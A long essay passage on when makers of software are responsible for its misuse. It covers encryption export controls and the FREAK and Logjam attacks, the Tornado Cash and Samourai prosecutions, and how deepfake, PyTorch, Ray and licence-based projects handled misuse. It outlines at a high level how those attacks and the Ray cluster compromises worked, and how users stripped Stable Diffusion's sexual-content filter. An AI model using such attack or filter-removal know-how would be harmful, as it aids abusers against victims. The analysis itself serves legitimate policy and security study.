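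The controls probably left most foreign users with weak encryption for several years, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser. That may have helped American intelligence agencies, but it would have done little against a terrorist group that knew about PGP.

American websites also had to accept weak connections so that foreign customers could use them, and programmers therefore built the export-grade methods into the software at both ends. Many left them there after 2000. In March 2015 researchers from several organisations, including Inria, France's national computing institute, announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could change the browser's request for a strong connection into a request for an export-grade one. The site replied with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, although they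 had not asked for it. The attacker could then work out the matching secret key in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing, and read or change what passed between the browser and the site. Many servers reused the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker who had worked out the secret key once could use it on many connections.

University of Michigan researchers found that about 26% of all servers offering encrypted web connections were vulnerable when the news came out. Among servers with certificates that browsers trusted, the figure was about 37%. The Inria team demonstrated the vulnerability on the public website of the National Security Agency, America's codebreaking agency.

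Two months later some of the same researchers announced Logjam, an attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing a key. Both computers start from the same large prime number, and anyone who does enough calculation on that prime in advance can quickly break each connection that uses it. Among the servers that still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, 82% used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. They estimated that with this one prime they could break connections to 7% of the million most popular websites.

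The export rules were only partly to blame. Nobody had to keep the weak methods after 2000, and FREAK also depended on a programming error. Neither announcement included evidence that criminals had used the flaw. But without the rules, programmers would have had no reason to build the weak methods. The people at risk in 2015 included the Americans the controls were meant to protect.

Today's limits on AI chips led Nvidia to design the H800, a chip with slower links, for China, much as the encryption controls led companies to make weaker products for export. The H800's weakness affects only the people who use it, because American computers do not have to accept anything from it. Encryption, however, has to work between two parties, so a deliberate flaw in one party's software puts the other at risk. A machine-learning library with a built-in weakness would be more dangerous than a slow chip,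 because companies around the world would build the same flawed code into their products.

### How far machine learning resembles encryption

PyTorch has millions of lines of code and Snuffle filled only a few pages, but the difference in size hardly matters now that anyone can download PyTorch in minutes. The rate of change matters more. A good encryption program could stay useful for years without alteration, while PyTorch's developers release new versions several times a year, partly to support new chips. Losing those updates would hurt a laboratory that trains very large models, but not someone who adapts an image model to a woman's face, because last year's version does that job equally well. The developers also could not withhold updates from one laboratory unless they stopped publishing them for everyone.

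The biggest difference from encryption is that some machine learning depends on access to many chips. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, and adapting an image model takes little more than a gaming card. For that kind of misuse the encryption precedent fits closely, and withholding the code would mostly burden people who aren't misusing it. But a training run like DeepSeek's takes millions of hours of chip time. A government that wants to prevent a run of that size can restrict the chips or the rented computing and leave the code alone. Governments didn't have that option with encryption in the 1990s, because suitable computers were already common in offices.

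Large-scale training also takes expertise that few people have. Once Zimmermann had written PGP, users only had to follow the manual. DeepSeek's engineers had the published software and still worked with Nvidia's staff to improve their chips' performance. A supplier can refuse such help to one customer without affecting the others, although AI systems that write good code are probably making human help less important. People who misuse image models seldom need expert help, because others have already built the difficult steps into easy-to-use programs.

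Independent suppliers made the encryption controls look increasingly futile. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, of which at least 167 used strong methods. Machine learning has fewer numerical frameworks, and the most popular began at American companies. Restricting their export would still have limited effect, because they are open source and China already has alternatives in Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. Losing PyTorch would slow and inconvenience Chinese developers, but it would not stop them. Advanced chips and large cloud services have far fewer suppliers, so refusing to sell them has more effect.

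Bernstein's point about hash functions largely applies to machine learning too. If a government controlled only programs built for making deepfakes, a competent programmer could write a short PyTorch script to do the same thing. The narrower control is still better than one that also covers PyTorch, and it can be useful even if some people evade it. Foreigners in the 1990s could have installed strong encryption, but most kept using browsers with weak encryption. People who make deepfakes of someone they know may behave similarly, since many seem to rely on ready-made tools. Making those tools harder to find could prevent more harm by casual abusers than the encryption controls prevented by spies, with little burden on anyone else. That is a reason to remove the tools from popular websites, even though they will still be available elsewhere.

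### Keeping a discovery secret

In December 2026 the American government is trying to contain methods of breaking encryption rather than encryption itself. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked the encryption now in use but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. It is unclear whether every laboratory paused. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) did not announce a pause. It said that the companies had separately found weaknesses,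 told the government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of PGP supports the argument. Containment has a better chance now than it did with PGP, because few people know the methods and using them would take a great deal of computing. It could still fail if someone steals the methods or finds them independently, so secrecy mainly gives everyone else time to replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to replace theirs by mid-2027.

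## Does releasing or running a tool make its maker a participant? The Tornado Cash cases

Prosecutors dropped the PGP investigation without charging anyone, so no court ruled on when programmers are guilty of crimes that strangers commit with their software. Courts have begun to answer that question in cases about Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its founders were Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in 2024, and a New York jury convicted Storm of a lesser crime in 2025. American prosecutors have also charged Semenov but have not brought him to trial.

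### How the mixer works

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a network that keeps a public record of every payment. The record shows addresses instead of names, but anyone who learns your address can look up what it has received and spent. An employer who pays you in ether, Ethereum's currency, could see that you later paid a clinic. Thieves have a similar problem, because investigators can follow stolen ether from address to address until someone tries to exchange it for dollars.

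A mixer pools many people's money to hide which deposit funded which withdrawal. One Tornado Cash pool accepts deposits of exactly 10 ether. When you deposit, your computer generates a secret number and sends the pool a scrambled version of it with the money. Days later, you use a previously unused address to send the pool a mathematical proof that you know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The pool pays 10 ether to the new address and marks the secret as spent. If 500 people have made deposits, an outsider sees 500 identical payments going in and others coming out, but cannot match them unless users reveal the connection, for example by withdrawing a minute after they deposit.

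Every withdrawal costs a small network fee, but the new address is empty, and funding it from the old one would link the two. People called relayers therefore submit withdrawals for users, pay the fee and keep a small part of the money withdrawn.

### What the founders controlled and earned

The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum network instead of on anyone's own server. The founders never held users' money, since only someone who knows the secret can withdraw a deposit. In 2020 they also gave up their power to change or stop the pools. After that, they could not freeze a thief's deposit, just as PyTorch's developers could not switch off a copy of their library.

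They could change other things. They ran a website that let people use the pools without writing code, and they influenced which relayers it offered. On paper, holders of a token called TORN took over decisions about Tornado Cash by voting. The Dutch judges thought this made little difference and, according to Digital Money Box's *Developing Financial Privacy Tools Was Today Criminalized by the Dutch Court*, still held the founders' company responsible for the website and the relayer system.

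The founders took no share of each withdrawal. They owned a large amount of TORN, and a change in early 2022 required relayers to lock up some TORN to be listed on the website. Demand for the token then depended partly on how many people used the mixer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* puts the founders' profits at more than $12 million. Storm's lawyers told the jury that he had not profited from what other people did with the software. That is true of any single withdrawal, but thieves who used the mixer still helped make his tokens valuable.

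### Alexey Pertsev

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 the district court of Oost-Brabant sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court's English summary, reports that $1.2 billion of the ether came from 36 thefts, and that a looser method of counting gave $2.2 billion. In the largest theft, the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea, took $625 million from the network behind the online game *Axie Infinity*, and almost $450 million of it went into Tornado Cash.

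Pertsev said he had wanted to give people privacy, that users were responsible for not abusing the tool, and that its design left him unable to prevent abuse. The judges answered that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so. They also noted that he had discussed particular hacks in chat groups, including the arrival of stolen ether in Tornado Cash, and had kept improving the tool. When victims and investigators contacted him, he told them he could do nothing.

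The argument about design is the most worrying for makers of downloadable software. The Dutch court treated the founders' choice to give up control as a reason to blame them, although most people think lacking control at least partly excuses a maker. heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash* quotes the judgment as calling the contracts' unchangeable nature "the result of deliberate decisions by the designers". But everyone who publishes open-source code also gives up control on purpose, so if that were enough for guilt, PyTorch's developers would be at risk too.

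Two other findings keep the judgment narrower than that. Hiding the origin of stolen money is itself the crime of laundering, so in the court's view Tornado Cash carried out the crime, and its founders were the perpetrators because it worked as they had designed it. PyTorch, by contrast, does arithmetic, which is not in itself a crime. A program that only undresses people in photographs is closer to a mixer in this respect. The judges also relied on what Pertsev knew about actual thefts. Such knowledge is especially important in Dutch law, where a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a criminal result can count as intending it.

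The Dutch court went too far when it said that Tornado Cash was not a legitimate tool. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, said he had used it to donate privately to Ukraine. The US Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, but that was roughly the value of all deposits. The court's higher figure for criminal money would be a little under a third of that total. This share is alarming, and far larger than anyone would expect for PyTorch, but it leaves a lot of money that nobody has tied to a crime.

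Pertsev appealed within days, and the court later let him leave prison while he waited for the appeal. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) describes a preliminary hearing, based on the account of a software developer who attended. Prosecutors had said that most people reached the pools through the founders' website, which matters because the website was the part the founders could change. Their evidence was 123 records from one relayer during one week. The defence argued that such a small sample could not show how criminals used the service. Even if most thieves used the website, they could have bypassed it, so blocking them there would have slowed them down without stopping them.

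### The ruling against the sanctions

In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use the pools for any purpose. Several users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or group has an interest. Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025), an American law firm, explains that the unchangeable smart contracts did not count as property under this law. The judges reasoned that nobody could own the contracts, because nobody could alter them or keep anyone else from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

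The judges did not consider whether the founders had committed crimes. Their reasoning supports Pertsev's claim that the pools were beyond his control, and Crypto Valley Journal reports that his lawyer has looked at using the ruling in the Dutch appeal. The ruling helps him less with the website. The Dutch judges had also already accepted that he could not change the pools and blamed him for making them that way, so the ruling doesn't resolve their objection.

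### Roman Storm

On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the other two charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to break sanctions against North Korea.

The name of the third crime is misleading, because the charge applies whether or not the business has a licence. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, identifies the provision involved as section 1960(b)(1)(C). That provision forbids a money-transmitting business to move funds that the defendant knows come from a crime. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) sensibly advises operators of mixers to ask a lawyer whether they need a licence, but a licence would not have protected Storm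 from this charge.

Prosecutors argued that Storm had done more than write code. The founders had paid for the infrastructure, advertised untraceable transfers and earned millions. Storm knew of many thefts whose proceeds went through the mixer. In April 2022 the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for the *Axie Infinity* theft, and the stolen ether kept flowing through Tornado Cash afterwards. At about that time the founders' website began to block addresses on the American sanctions list, but a thief could easily avoid the block by first moving the ether to an address that was not on the list.

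The defence replied that users kept control of their money, that Storm could not control the pools, and that he had never agreed with any criminal to do anything. In September 2025 his lawyers asked the judge to acquit him despite the verdict. They argued in their motion, which DeFi Education Fund quotes, that failing to stop a wrong does not amount to agreeing to help with it.

Jurors did not explain their votes. They may all have thought Storm knew he was moving stolen money, while some doubted that he had joined a plan to hide it or to help North Korea. If so, their votes divided the charges where the intent view would, because that view holds that knowing about a wrong is not enough to make someone a participant in it.

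Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard arguments on Storm's acquittal motion in April 2026. She asked the prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. She asked whether maintaining it was, and he suggested that it could be. "You were better off before you started talking," she told him, though she warned both sides against reading much into her questions. Storm's lawyers relied on *Cox*, which the Supreme Court had decided two weeks earlier. It held that an internet provider is not liable merely for knowing what its customers do. The prosecutors said *Cox* bore "no resemblance" to Storm's case, because he had deployed, maintained and updated the mixer while collecting millions.

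Prosecutors want to retry Storm on the two undecided charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the new trial is due to start on 26 April 2027. As of late August 2026, Failla had not ruled on the acquittal motion. Storm has complained that Chainalysis, a company that helped the government trace the money, itself ran a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 and earned fees from it. That doesn't make him innocent, but it weakens the argument that earning money from the mixer shows a criminal purpose.

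### Samourai Wallet and Uniswap

Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill founded Samourai Wallet, a mixer for bitcoin. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025) says the service facilitated more than $200 million in illegal transactions. As with Tornado Cash, users kept the keys to their own money. But the company's server arranged each round of mixing, and the company collected fees for this. The founders had also openly sought criminal customers. On a darknet forum, Hill recommended the product to someone who wanted to clean dirty bitcoin, and Rodriguez described mixing in a private message as "money laundering for bitcoin".

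Both pleaded guilty in the summer of 2025 to conspiring to run a business that transmitted criminal money, and prosecutors dropped a laundering charge that carried up to 20 years. Rodriguez received five years in prison and Hill four. Before the indictment, staff at the Treasury office that regulates money transmitters had told the prosecutors that a wallet like Samourai's, which never held customers' money, probably did not need a licence. Because of the pleas, no jury considered this point in the defendants' favour.

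By contrast, the suit against Uniswap's developer failed. Uniswap is a set of smart contracts for swapping cryptocurrency tokens. Anyone can create a token and offer it there, so swindlers create worthless ones, wait for people to buy them and disappear with the money. Investors who had lost money this way could not find the swindlers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, which developed the contracts and ran the main website for using them. Judge Failla, who later presided over Storm's trial, dismissed the suit in 2023, comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone had used the car to rob a bank. An appeals court upheld her dismissal of the federal securities claims but told her to consider the state-law claims separately. In 2026 she dismissed those too, because the investors had not shown that the company knew about the particular frauds and gave them substantial help.

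Uniswap Labs could remove tokens from its website, and sometimes did, so it had about as much control over its site as the Tornado Cash founders had over theirs. It differed in what it knew. Nobody alleged that its staff had watched a famous theft pass through the contracts and carried on, and nobody had evidence that they had recruited swindlers, as Hill had recruited launderers. Swapping tokens also harms no one unless the seller is lying, and the contracts treat honest and fraudulent tokens the same way. Uniswap was defending a civil suit, in which the investors had to prove fraud by somebody else and then connect the company to it. Storm's prosecutors had a statute that covers anyone whose business knowingly moves criminal money, so Uniswap's victory does not mean that Failla will acquit him.

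### Developers of "neutral tools"

Two weeks after Storm's conviction, Matthew R. Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, tried to reassure the cryptocurrency industry. He said that developers are not criminally liable for contributing to an open-source project unless they specifically intend to assist a crime, and that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible when other people misuse those tools (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*).

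He also promised, more narrowly, that the department would approve no new charges for the crime of which Storm had just been convicted where software is truly decentralised, only automates payments between users, and leaves nobody else with custody and control of users' money. Prosecutors could still bring other charges if they found criminal intent, and would consider everything a person did, "end-to-end". Based on the speech, the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) advises developers to take precautions wherever they do have control.

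The decision to retry Storm conflicts with this policy, but less directly than Crypto Valley Journal claims. The promise covered new charges, and Storm's were two years old. Prosecutors want to retry him for money laundering and sanctions evasion, which Galeotti said the department would keep prosecuting. The prosecutors in New York also do not accept that Storm merely wrote a neutral tool, because of the website, the advertising and the profits. They might not bring the money-transmitting charge today, depending on whether "truly decentralized" describes only the pools or the whole service around them.

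*Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, the suit over a toolkit that could download pirated books, raised a similar question about whether to judge the part or the whole. Looking only at the part hurt the maker in that case, because the scripts were worse than the toolkit as a whole, but it helps Tornado Cash's founders, because nobody could control the pools. Judging each part separately still seems right in both cases. The founders would then answer for the website and the relayer list, which they ran, and separately for the decision to release pools that no one could stop.

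Galeotti's promise and the Dutch judgment also give developers opposite incentives. American developers have reason to keep no control over their software after release, because this makes prosecution less likely, while a Dutch court may hold the same choice against a developer at sentencing. The American approach is easier to follow, but it rewards developers for making abuse impossible to stop. In machine learning, it would favour a company that releases an image model for anyone to download over one that keeps the model on its own servers, where it can refuse some requests.

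### Bills to protect developers

Prosecutors can go back on a promise whenever they want, so 66 organisations that asked the Trump administration to drop Storm's case have also looked to Congress. The House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets, by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. Under the House version, blockchain developers who cannot control users' money are not money transmitters. On 15 September 2026 the bill got 49 votes in the Senate, with 50 against, short of the 60 it needed to go forward, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). It was still pending in October. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

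In February 2026, members of both parties introduced a shorter bill that would limit the money-transmitting crime to businesses that control their customers' funds. Under either bill, someone in Storm's position could still face charges of money laundering or sanctions evasion. Neither bill would help makers of machine-learning software, who don't need protection from a law on moving money.

### From mixers to machine learning

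Encouraging criminals did the most damage to the Samourai founders, and machine-learning makers can easily avoid it. If a user asks on a library's support forum how to fit an image model to photographs of a colleague who hasn't agreed to it, a maintainer who explains how is behaving as Hill did on the darknet forum. So is an agent-framework company that publishes a tutorial on getting an agent past a bank's identity checks, or a cloud provider that advertises that it ignores complaints. It is less clear whether advertising privacy, as Tornado Cash did, counts as encouragement, since honest customers want privacy too.

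Specific knowledge separates the cases best, though it is less clear how specific that knowledge must be before a developer is guilty. *Tornado Cash* (2024), an article from the Dutch law firm Hertoghs Advocaten, raises this question. Tornado Cash's founders could learn a great deal about their users' crimes because Ethereum's record is public. Once the FBI had named the thieves, anyone could watch the stolen ether enter the pools. A library maintainer has no such record of what users do.

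A company that offers an agent framework may know much more. Suppose it publishes the framework free and also sells a hosted service that runs customers' agents and logs each step. If one customer's agent sends 5,000 emails a day posing as a tax office, the company's logs will show it. The company has no reason to read every customer's log, but after a victim forwards one of the emails, it can find the agent in minutes. If it then does nothing, it is in much the same position as Storm after the FBI's announcement, but with less excuse, because it can switch the agent off. It can't switch off an agent that someone runs at home on the free framework.

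Pertsev could truthfully tell victims that he had no way to recover their money, but a cloud provider that receives a well-documented complaint can do something about it.

Continuing control is harder to apply as a test, because the prosecutor suggested that maintaining a tool might be a crime even when creating it was not. PyTorch's maintainers fix errors every week, and abusers benefit from the fixes along with everyone else. If that made maintainers participants, their safest course would be to publish a library and then abandon it, which would leave hospitals and banks running code that nobody repairs. The suggestion makes sense only for someone who keeps a service running for people they know to be criminals. Storm could be accused of that for his updates, but PyTorch's maintainers could not be for a faster way of multiplying arrays. A cloud provider fits the description best, because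 it renews its help every hour that it leaves an abuser's account open.

Income from use is weak evidence by itself, as Chainalysis's fees show. A PyTorch maintainer on a company's payroll earns the same however many people abuse the library. Cloud providers bill by the hour, so they profit from each abuser more directly than Storm did. Still, an hour on one graphics card brings in a few dollars, which gives nobody a motive to protect a customer. But if a fraud ring spends $20,000 a month on hosted agents and a sales manager keeps its account open after well-founded complaints, the money helps explain why.

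Courts also asked whether makers had ignored a chance to act. Storm's website block suggests that a precaution the maker knows to be useless may do little to defend them. Library developers have few better precautions available after release, but the Tornado Cash founders had some. They could have blocked addresses that had recently received money from a sanctioned one, or shut the website down. Thieves with technical skill would still have reached the pools, but others might have given up. Likewise, a cloud provider that closes an abuser's account should check whether someone uses the same payment card to open another the next day.

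### What does not carry over from money transmission

American law imposes special duties on businesses that move other people's money. They must register with the Treasury, get licences in most states, identify customers and report suspicious payments. It is also a crime for such a business to knowingly move criminal money, even if its owner doesn't share the criminals' aims. Storm's conviction depends on Congress's long-standing decision that people who move money must watch for crime. The main dispute is whether software whose authors never hold the money counts as moving it.

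No similar law covers people who supply arithmetic libraries, agent software or rented processors. To convict a cloud provider over a customer's deepfakes, American prosecutors would normally have to prove that it conspired with the customer or intentionally aided the crime. The closest charges in Storm's trial were the two on which the jury deadlocked. The deadlock is therefore a better guide than the conviction to how such a prosecution might go, and it suggests that evidence of knowledge and profit may not convince a jury that a maker meant to help.

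This could change if the Commerce Department revived its proposal that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks verify theirs. A provider could then be punished for failing to check, whatever it intended. The rule would not affect PyTorch, which has no customers to verify.

Sanctions law already applies to cloud providers, because it does not depend on what kind of service a company sells. An American provider that rents processors to the Lazarus Group can face a civil fine even if it did not know who the customer was. The *Axie Infinity* thieves could use Tornado Cash without an account, but they would need one to rent a processor, and the provider is expected to check the name on it against the sanctions list.

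## What makers of machine-learning software and cloud services have done about misuse

Few rules other than sanctions law require makers of machine-learning software to act against misuse, so most of their responses have been voluntary. Some have banned abusers from their forums, fixed security flaws or written licences that forbid harmful uses. Companies that run hosted services have deleted files and cut off customers. Developers of downloadable software often say they cannot see or stop misuse, but critics think they could do more than they admit.

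### Rules in a deepfake project

Widder, Nafus and colleagues, in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), interviewed 11 people from an open-source project whose software replaces one person's face with another's in videos. An anonymous Reddit user had posted the first widely available code for this, and the project's original leader copied it to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use a program for any purpose and requires people who distribute altered versions to use the same terms.

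The leaders state publicly that the software is for ethical uses and not for changing faces without consent. Anyone who discusses sexual material on their chat server faces an immediate ban. This includes consensual pornography, because the leaders don't want to investigate who has consented. One of them said a request might concern the user's wife or a neighbour's 12-year-old girl, and that he would not take the time to find out which. The code itself has no restrictions, so someone banned from the server can still use it.

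Participants gave several reasons for leaving the code unchanged. They believed the GPL ruled out any control over use. A stricter licence would need the agreement of many past contributors, some of them anonymous, or a complete rewrite. The leaders had discussed a filter to block pornography and a watermark to mark videos as fake, but expected someone to remove them. One leader feared a filter would drive users to an unfiltered copy run by people with no ethical rules. Others thought deepfakes would spread whatever the project did, since several rival programs already existed.

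The GPL is a weaker reason than they supposed, because it stops developers from restricting what others do with the code but not from putting a filter in their own version. The argument about rivals has the flaw that Thompson found in "someone else would have done it", which is that accepting the excuse for one person means accepting it for everyone.

The argument about removable filters is better, though one participant doubted it. He thought most people who wanted to make abusive pornography had no interest in how the software worked, so a restriction would stop many of them and leave only good programmers. The release of the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 was a partial test. Its code blanked out pictures it classed as sexual, and users soon shared instructions for turning this off by changing a line or two. The developers were right that people remove filters, but nobody counted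 the users who gave up after getting a blank picture.

The project's leaders could also see more of how people used their program than makers of downloadable software usually can. One sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using it for pornography. He tried not to read those parts and used the reports to fix errors, but admitted that "you could argue that I should ban people". A crash report doesn't show whether the person in the video consented, but he knew of particular sexual uses and kept improving the software for everyone, including those users.

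Nobody measured whether the rules reduced abuse. Widder and colleagues relied on the interviews and on watching the project's discussions, which can show that members took the rules seriously but not what banned users did next. Refusing help probably had some effect, because the program was hard to use well and beginners needed advice. Several participants saw that difficulty as a safeguard in itself, but it was temporary because the leaders were working to make the results more realistic.

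The project adopted its rules partly because of outside pressure. After news reports linked it to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub hid it behind a login page and Discord banned some of its members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this pressure. GitHub lifted the login requirement only after he adopted a code of conduct and removed pornographic images from old discussions. According to the leaders, a rival project whose GitHub page linked to a pornographic website faced no such restrictions.

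Widder and colleagues place harms on a continuum between implementation and use, which roughly matches the difference between defects and misuse. Developers can repair a harm of implementation, such as biased results from poor training data, without changing what the software is for, but no repair removes a harm of use. Openness helps with harms of implementation because anyone can inspect the code. One participant recalled a closed-source deepfake app whose author had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it, which is harder to do in open-source software. But openness also makes harmful use easier to spread, and nobody can inspect what users do in private.

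### Fixing security flaws

Security flaws are mostly harms of implementation, and PyTorch's developers have accepted responsibility for them. Until 2025, opening a tampered model file in PyTorch could give an attacker control of the computer. PyTorch's loading function relied on pickle, Python's format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions to run any code.

PyTorch already had a safer mode for loading saved model files, which accepts only arrays of numbers and a short list of approved types, but users had to switch it on. In version 2.6, released in January 2025, the developers made it the default. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained in a post on the project's forum that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had recently attacked large training runs, partly by hiding code in saved model files. The change broke some existing programs until their developers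 approved particular types or turned the safer mode off. PyTorch's developers accepted this disruption for what they called an important security improvement.

The safer mode has had flaws too. OSV's *torch.load with weights_only=True leads to remote code execution*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a way to run an attacker's code even with the mode switched on. Version 2.6 fixed this. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, fixed in version 2.10, that let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. Nobody seems to have published a count of the attacks that the new default has prevented, but it works by refusing to load files that rely on the old behaviour unless the user explicitly allows it.

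Anyscale, the company that leads development of Ray, took much longer to accept a similar duty. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work over a cluster of computers. Anyone who can reach a cluster's control panel over the network can submit a program for Ray to run, and for years Ray did not check who they were. In November 2023 security researchers reported this as one of five vulnerabilities. Anyscale fixed the other four but wrote in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the missing check was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

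Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run other people's code, so users have to keep their clusters off the public internet. It also feared that a built-in password would make users careless about their networks. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the US government's entry for the flaw, still labels it "Disputed". Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca replied, in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, that Ray could at least have blocked connections from outside the local network by default.

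Many users did not follow Anyscale's advice and left Ray exposed to the internet. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who found exposed clusters, used them to mine cryptocurrency and stole data. The attackers got in by submitting jobs as any user would, then used Ray's scheduling feature to spread to every machine in the cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand in their first investigation. The number of victims must be far smaller, and some of the servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz also work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks.

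In November 2025 Ray's developers added an optional check that requires every request to carry a secret token. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called it a missing layer in Ray's security. When someone registered a new vulnerability because the check was off by default, the body that runs the vulnerability numbering system had the entry rejected because the behaviour was not a flaw under the vendor's own security model, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). A maker can thus partly decide what counts as a defect by describing what its product is meant to do.

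After attackers exploited a second flaw, Anyscale promised in *Ray CVE-2025-62593 KEV*, from August 2026, to make the check the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on for most single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 for all clusters.

Anyscale's warning was a fair defence in 2023, when it was reasonable to expect companies running clusters to protect their own networks. It became a poor defence once the attacks were public, because using a token takes users little effort and Anyscale knew that many of them had ignored the warning. The case is hard to classify as a defect or misuse because the attackers used Ray as it was designed to work. But the developers could fix the problem without changing Ray's purpose, so it falls near the implementation end of the continuum.

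The PyTorch and Ray cases suggest that makers accept duties about security more readily than duties about misuse, though two projects are a small sample and Ray's developers took nearly three years to do so. One reason is that security protects a maker's own users, who complain and may leave, whereas misuse can harm people who are not customers, such as the woman in the photographs. Security flaws are also listed publicly with numbers and dates, which embarrasses a maker that ignores them, and no comparable register exists for misuse.

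Removable safeguards work well when they protect the person running the software, but much less well when they protect someone else. A PyTorch user can turn off the safer loading mode by changing one setting, which is as easy as removing a filter from a deepfake program. But a user worried about tampered files leaves the mode on, while someone making a deepfake wants to remove the filter.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

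Free and open-source licences remove authors' control over what others do with their code. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) points out that this is much of their appeal. Developers who want to keep some control have written other licences. The best known in machine learning are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which a group of researchers proposed in 2018.

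A typical RAIL licence lets people use, copy and adapt a model free of charge, provided they avoid a list of harmful uses. Anyone who passes on the model or an adapted version must impose the same list on the next person. Stable Diffusion first came out under such a licence. Its list forbids breaking the law, exploiting children, and defaming or harassing people, but does not mention deepfakes. The licensor also reserves the right to restrict a user who breaks the rules, remotely if necessary, though this has little practical effect when the copy is on a private computer.

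Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 repositories of models and software had adopted licences of this kind by the end of 2023. Many repository owners probably had no choice, because anyone who published an adapted version of Stable Diffusion had to keep its terms. The repositories are mostly for models, and PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX still use ordinary open-source licences.

Courts could probably enforce some of these terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US federal appeals court ruled that the developer of free software for model railways could sue for copyright infringement after a company ignored his licence's conditions. It is less certain that copyright protects a machine-learning model's parameters, because a computer calculates them. If it doesn't, the licensor has to show that the user agreed to a contract. No court seems to have enforced a RAIL licence's list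 of harmful uses against anyone. The woman in the photographs could not sue under the licence because she is not a party to it. The company that released the model would have to find out who her abuser was and bring the case itself.

Licence terms have not always prevented misuse. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's language model Llama for intelligence work, although Meta's terms forbid military uses. Meta said that the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back, and nothing suggests that the researchers stopped. Stable Diffusion's licence bans harassment, yet Hawkins and colleagues found that people had published thousands of versions of the model for making deepfakes. Licences probably have more effect on companies with lawyers than on individuals who intend to harm someone.

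Open-source developers object to use restrictions for practical reasons as well as because of the definition of open source. In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford released software under a licence that required people to use it "for Good, not Evil". Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, classed such software as not free, and other projects wrote replacements to avoid it. Crockford told audiences that a large company's lawyers had asked him for an exemption, and that he had given the company and its "minions" permission to use his program for evil. The lawyers had a real problem, because nobody could tell them what a court would count as evil.

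The RAIL lists are more precise, but they would still cause problems in a shared library. A program that uses 50 libraries might have to comply with 50 lists. The GPL forbids distributors to add restrictions, so a developer could not distribute GPL code combined with code under a RAIL licence. These problems are a good reason not to put a list of harmful uses in PyTorch's licence. They matter much less for a program with a narrow purpose, such as copying a face, because few other projects build on it.

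### Rules on hosting sites

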